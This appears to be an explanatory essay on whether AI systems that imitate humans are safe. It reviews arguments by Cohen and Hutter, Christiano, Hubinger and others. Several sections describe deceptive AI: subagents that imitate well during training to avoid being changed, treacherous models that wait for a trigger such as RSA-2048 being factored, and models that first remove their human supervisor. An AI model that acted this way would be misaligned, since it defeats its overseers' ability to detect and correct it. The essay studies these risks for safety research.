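Matthew Barnett raised a different objection when Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. No human has ever taken control of humanity, but Barnett argued that this is because nobody has been able to, so it isn't evidence about whether people would want to. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted to acquire $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, assuming they could get and spend it. Grilo replied that most people lose interest in taking risks for more wealth once they have plenty, that people gain power gradually, and that many imitators would keep each other in check.

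The objection concerns the base rate p, which depends on the environment as well as the person. History is evidence about people with ordinary abilities, but an imitator that works much faster than a person, or runs as a million copies, should be compared with a person who has the same advantages, and no such person has existed. Barnett still thought imitation learning was probably safe, but his reason was that he doubted it would make AI systems extremely powerful.

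He and Grilo agreed that the vast majority of people wouldn't want humanity to die out. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, replied that some people do want this, and that an imitator of such people could easily be an extinction risk. A developer can avoid imitating a known extremist, but an exact imitator of a large population would sometimes act like its rare members. If one person in 100,000 would accept extinction, the imitator would act like that person in about one run in 100,000.

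### Christiano's simulated beings

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitators would be dangerous. Four don't depend on rare errors. One of these, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which would discover that the best plan is to take control. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning subroutine only outputs a plan, and the argument gives no reason why the rest of the system would carry it out. The other two involve rare, well-timed errors, which a small ε allows.

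Paul Christiano published one of them in 2016. It concerns the idealised learner described earlier, which weighs every possible program and favours short ones. Theorists call this weighting the Solomonoff prior. The argument has four steps:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. The beings work out that a predictor somewhere may be running their universe as one of its candidate explanations.
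3. They produce data that might match what the predictor has observed. Most of their guesses are wrong, but those that happen to match keep their place among the predictor's explanations.
4. At a moment when the prediction matters, they output a deliberate mistake that serves their own interests, and the predictor repeats it.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* defends the first step by arguing that describing a universe with laws takes very few bits. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, produces very complex behaviour, and evolution could plausibly produce agents with preferences inside such a universe.

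Cohen and Hutter object that the beings add unnecessary complexity. To match human data, the beings have to sample from some distribution over important worlds that they might influence. Another program can sample from that distribution directly, without simulating the beings. Both programs also have to specify where on Earth the data come from, so including the beings doesn't reduce complexity there. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation involving the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too.

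However, the imitator is not necessarily safe just because the ordinary explanation is simpler. Like the programs that switch plans after an unprecedented event, the beings' explanation keeps some weight even if it is longer. If it is ten bits longer, it keeps about 0.1% of the weight, and the imitator makes the mistake with that probability when the moment comes. If it is ten bits shorter, it has 99.9% of the weight from the start.

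Nobody has counted the bits that Christiano's argument depends on. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* partly concedes the point to him, though with many reservations. The idealised predictor doesn't account for running on a computer inside the universe it predicts, and this mistake might be exploitable. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems that people will actually build.

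### A subsystem that waits

The other argument adapts *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, to imitation. It concerns one trained network rather than every possible program. Training might produce a subsystem with goals of its own, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent. If the subagent understood that training changes the network whenever its predictions are wrong, it would imitate people well during training to avoid being changed. Its predictions would match the recordings as well as an honest network's, so nobody could use the recordings to tell the two apart. After training, the subagent could act on its own goals at a time it chose.

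Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues say only that this might happen, and draw their examples from reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter then give two reasons to doubt that it would happen with imitators.

The first concerns what the subagent would believe. For each prediction, a subagent only needs to understand how its choices affect the computation it is part of. A model in which those choices also affect the outside world is more complicated and gives it no advantage during training. Hubinger had argued in the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that any system with access to internet text could work out the year and find other clues to whether it was still in training. Cohen and Hutter accept that a good imitator knows a lot about the world, but they claim that this is different from having a model of how its own outputs change the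 world.

The second reason is that training should replace the subagent with something that always approves, and use its parameters for something else. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates people, and Cohen and Hutter remark that "a rock could do that". The subagent can't prevent its replacement by choosing its outputs carefully, because it can essentially only approve or not, and not approving would make the predictions worse and lead to larger changes during training.

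Cohen and Hutter expect training to degrade a subagent that goes unused. This is the paper's most specific argument for safety, but they call it "not a knockdown argument". It depends on the same parameters both imitating people and running the subagent, so that training improves the imitation without preserving the subagent. They compare this to a network trained to recognise both pictures and music, which would get worse at music if it practised only on pictures. They don't say how quickly the subagent would degrade or test whether it does, and training might not remove a subagent that takes up little of a very large network.

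### Choosing the moment

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano and Cohen argued about "treacherous models", programs that copy the human correctly until a well-chosen moment. The setting was the one from the earlier section on Theorem 5, where a cautious learner asks the human for help when its shortlisted models disagree.

Christiano started from the premise that a competent treacherous model would err very rarely, with a probability below one over the feasible training time. Such a model will probably never make a mistake during training, so training can't eliminate it. How much this matters depends on how much prior weight treacherous models have compared with the correct model. In a simplified setting, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, estimated that the learner would need to ask for help about as many times as the ratio between the two weights, plus a small logarithmic term.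 A ratio of 1,000 would mean about a thousand requests. Christiano thought the ratio might well be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more.

Cohen's best guess was that the correct model is simpler than a treacherous one, because a treacherous model has to compute both what the human would do and when to act differently. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a longer one and run it, so a treacherous model might find a compact description of the human that the obvious model lacks. For models a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the correct one needed 100 more bits than the treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion.

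They also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected many treacherous models to act at the same few moments, when a wrong prediction would have the greatest effect, so a single request for help would expose all of them. Christiano answered that a competent model would avoid moments when the learner was 99.99% likely to ask for help and wait for one when it wasn't. Cohen replied that no such moment exists while the correct model is on the shortlist, because a treacherous model triggers the request by departing from the correct model's prediction. Treacherous models as a group would benefit from acting at different times and exhausting the human's patience, but no individual model would gain by going first.

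Cohen's reply works only for a learner that asks for help. An ordinary imitator samples from its predictions without checking whether its internal explanations agree, so a treacherous component with enough of the weight could act at any moment.

The earlier example of ten billion models, from another commenter, Koen Holtman, makes the distinction between one-step and many-step catastrophes less clear. His treacherous models all have different goals, but they agree on the fatal action because each goal requires removing the human supervisor first. The models disagree about everything afterwards, so the learner asks for help, but no supervisor is left to answer. The first step is a disaster even if the models' later plans never succeed. This weakens premise 2, since systems with different goals can still agree on the first step.

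### Would the copy stay faithful in new circumstances?

A long catastrophe would take an imitator far beyond the situations in its recordings. Participants in a 2025 exchange on an online forum for alignment researchers disagreed about what imitators do there. One side argued that people learn from experience, so a sufficiently good copy of a person would learn too and would go on acting as that person would. That side accepted that present methods don't copy people faithfully enough for this.

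The sceptic compared people to AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. In the sceptic's thought experiment, a network is trained on a record of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster, then asked to predict the next stages of improvement until it plays far better than any human. The sceptic was sure this would fail, because AlphaZero improves by changing its own parameters over millions of games, not by predicting its own progress. The sceptic thought human learning over months and years would be just as hard to copy. The optimist thought a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero did.

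If the sceptic is right, a pure imitator in unfamiliar territory is more likely to be confused than skilled. Confusion makes a hundred-step plan less likely, which is close to Barnett's reason for optimism, but it doesn't reduce the risk of disasters that take one wrong action. It also gives developers a reason to add some other form of learning. The sceptic's example was a Pac-Man player trained to copy people who are kind to the ghosts. If developers then train it to maximise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. The argument that people rarely cause catastrophes would no longer apply to the resulting system.

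### Where the two sides part

Testers can investigate part of the disagreement about how errors are distributed by writing a first mistake into the history and letting the imitator continue, instead of waiting for a rare mistake to occur. Suppose the imitator takes the first step of some dangerous plan in at most 1% of runs, and testers start 3,000 simulated runs just after that step. If none of them ends in disaster, the rule of three limits the chance of continuing to disaster to 0.1%, and the plan's total probability to about 10⁻⁵. Ordinary testing would take about 300,000 runs to reach the same limit. The method covers only the first steps that testers think of, and it assumes that the imitator treats an inserted mistake like one of its own.

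The other disagreement is whether a learned subsystem could choose when to cause a catastrophe, and this kind of test can't settle it. In the 2021 discussion, Hubinger gave the example of a model that waits until somebody has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor. Testers can't produce that signal, just as they can't forge someone else's digital signature. Kosoy suggested training a network on artificial worlds drawn from the same distribution as the real one, so that it could never tell training from use. Hubinger doubted that a competitive system could be kept from telling the difference.

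The confidence needed that an imitator has no treacherous subsystem depends on the claim being made. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitators differently from agents trained to plan over the long term, whose risks they consider much greater. Showing that a treacherous subsystem is unlikely may be enough to support that distinction. A developer would need far more certainty to claim that an imitator is as safe as the person it copies, since even a small chance that such a subsystem exists can outweigh the person's own risk of causing a catastrophe.
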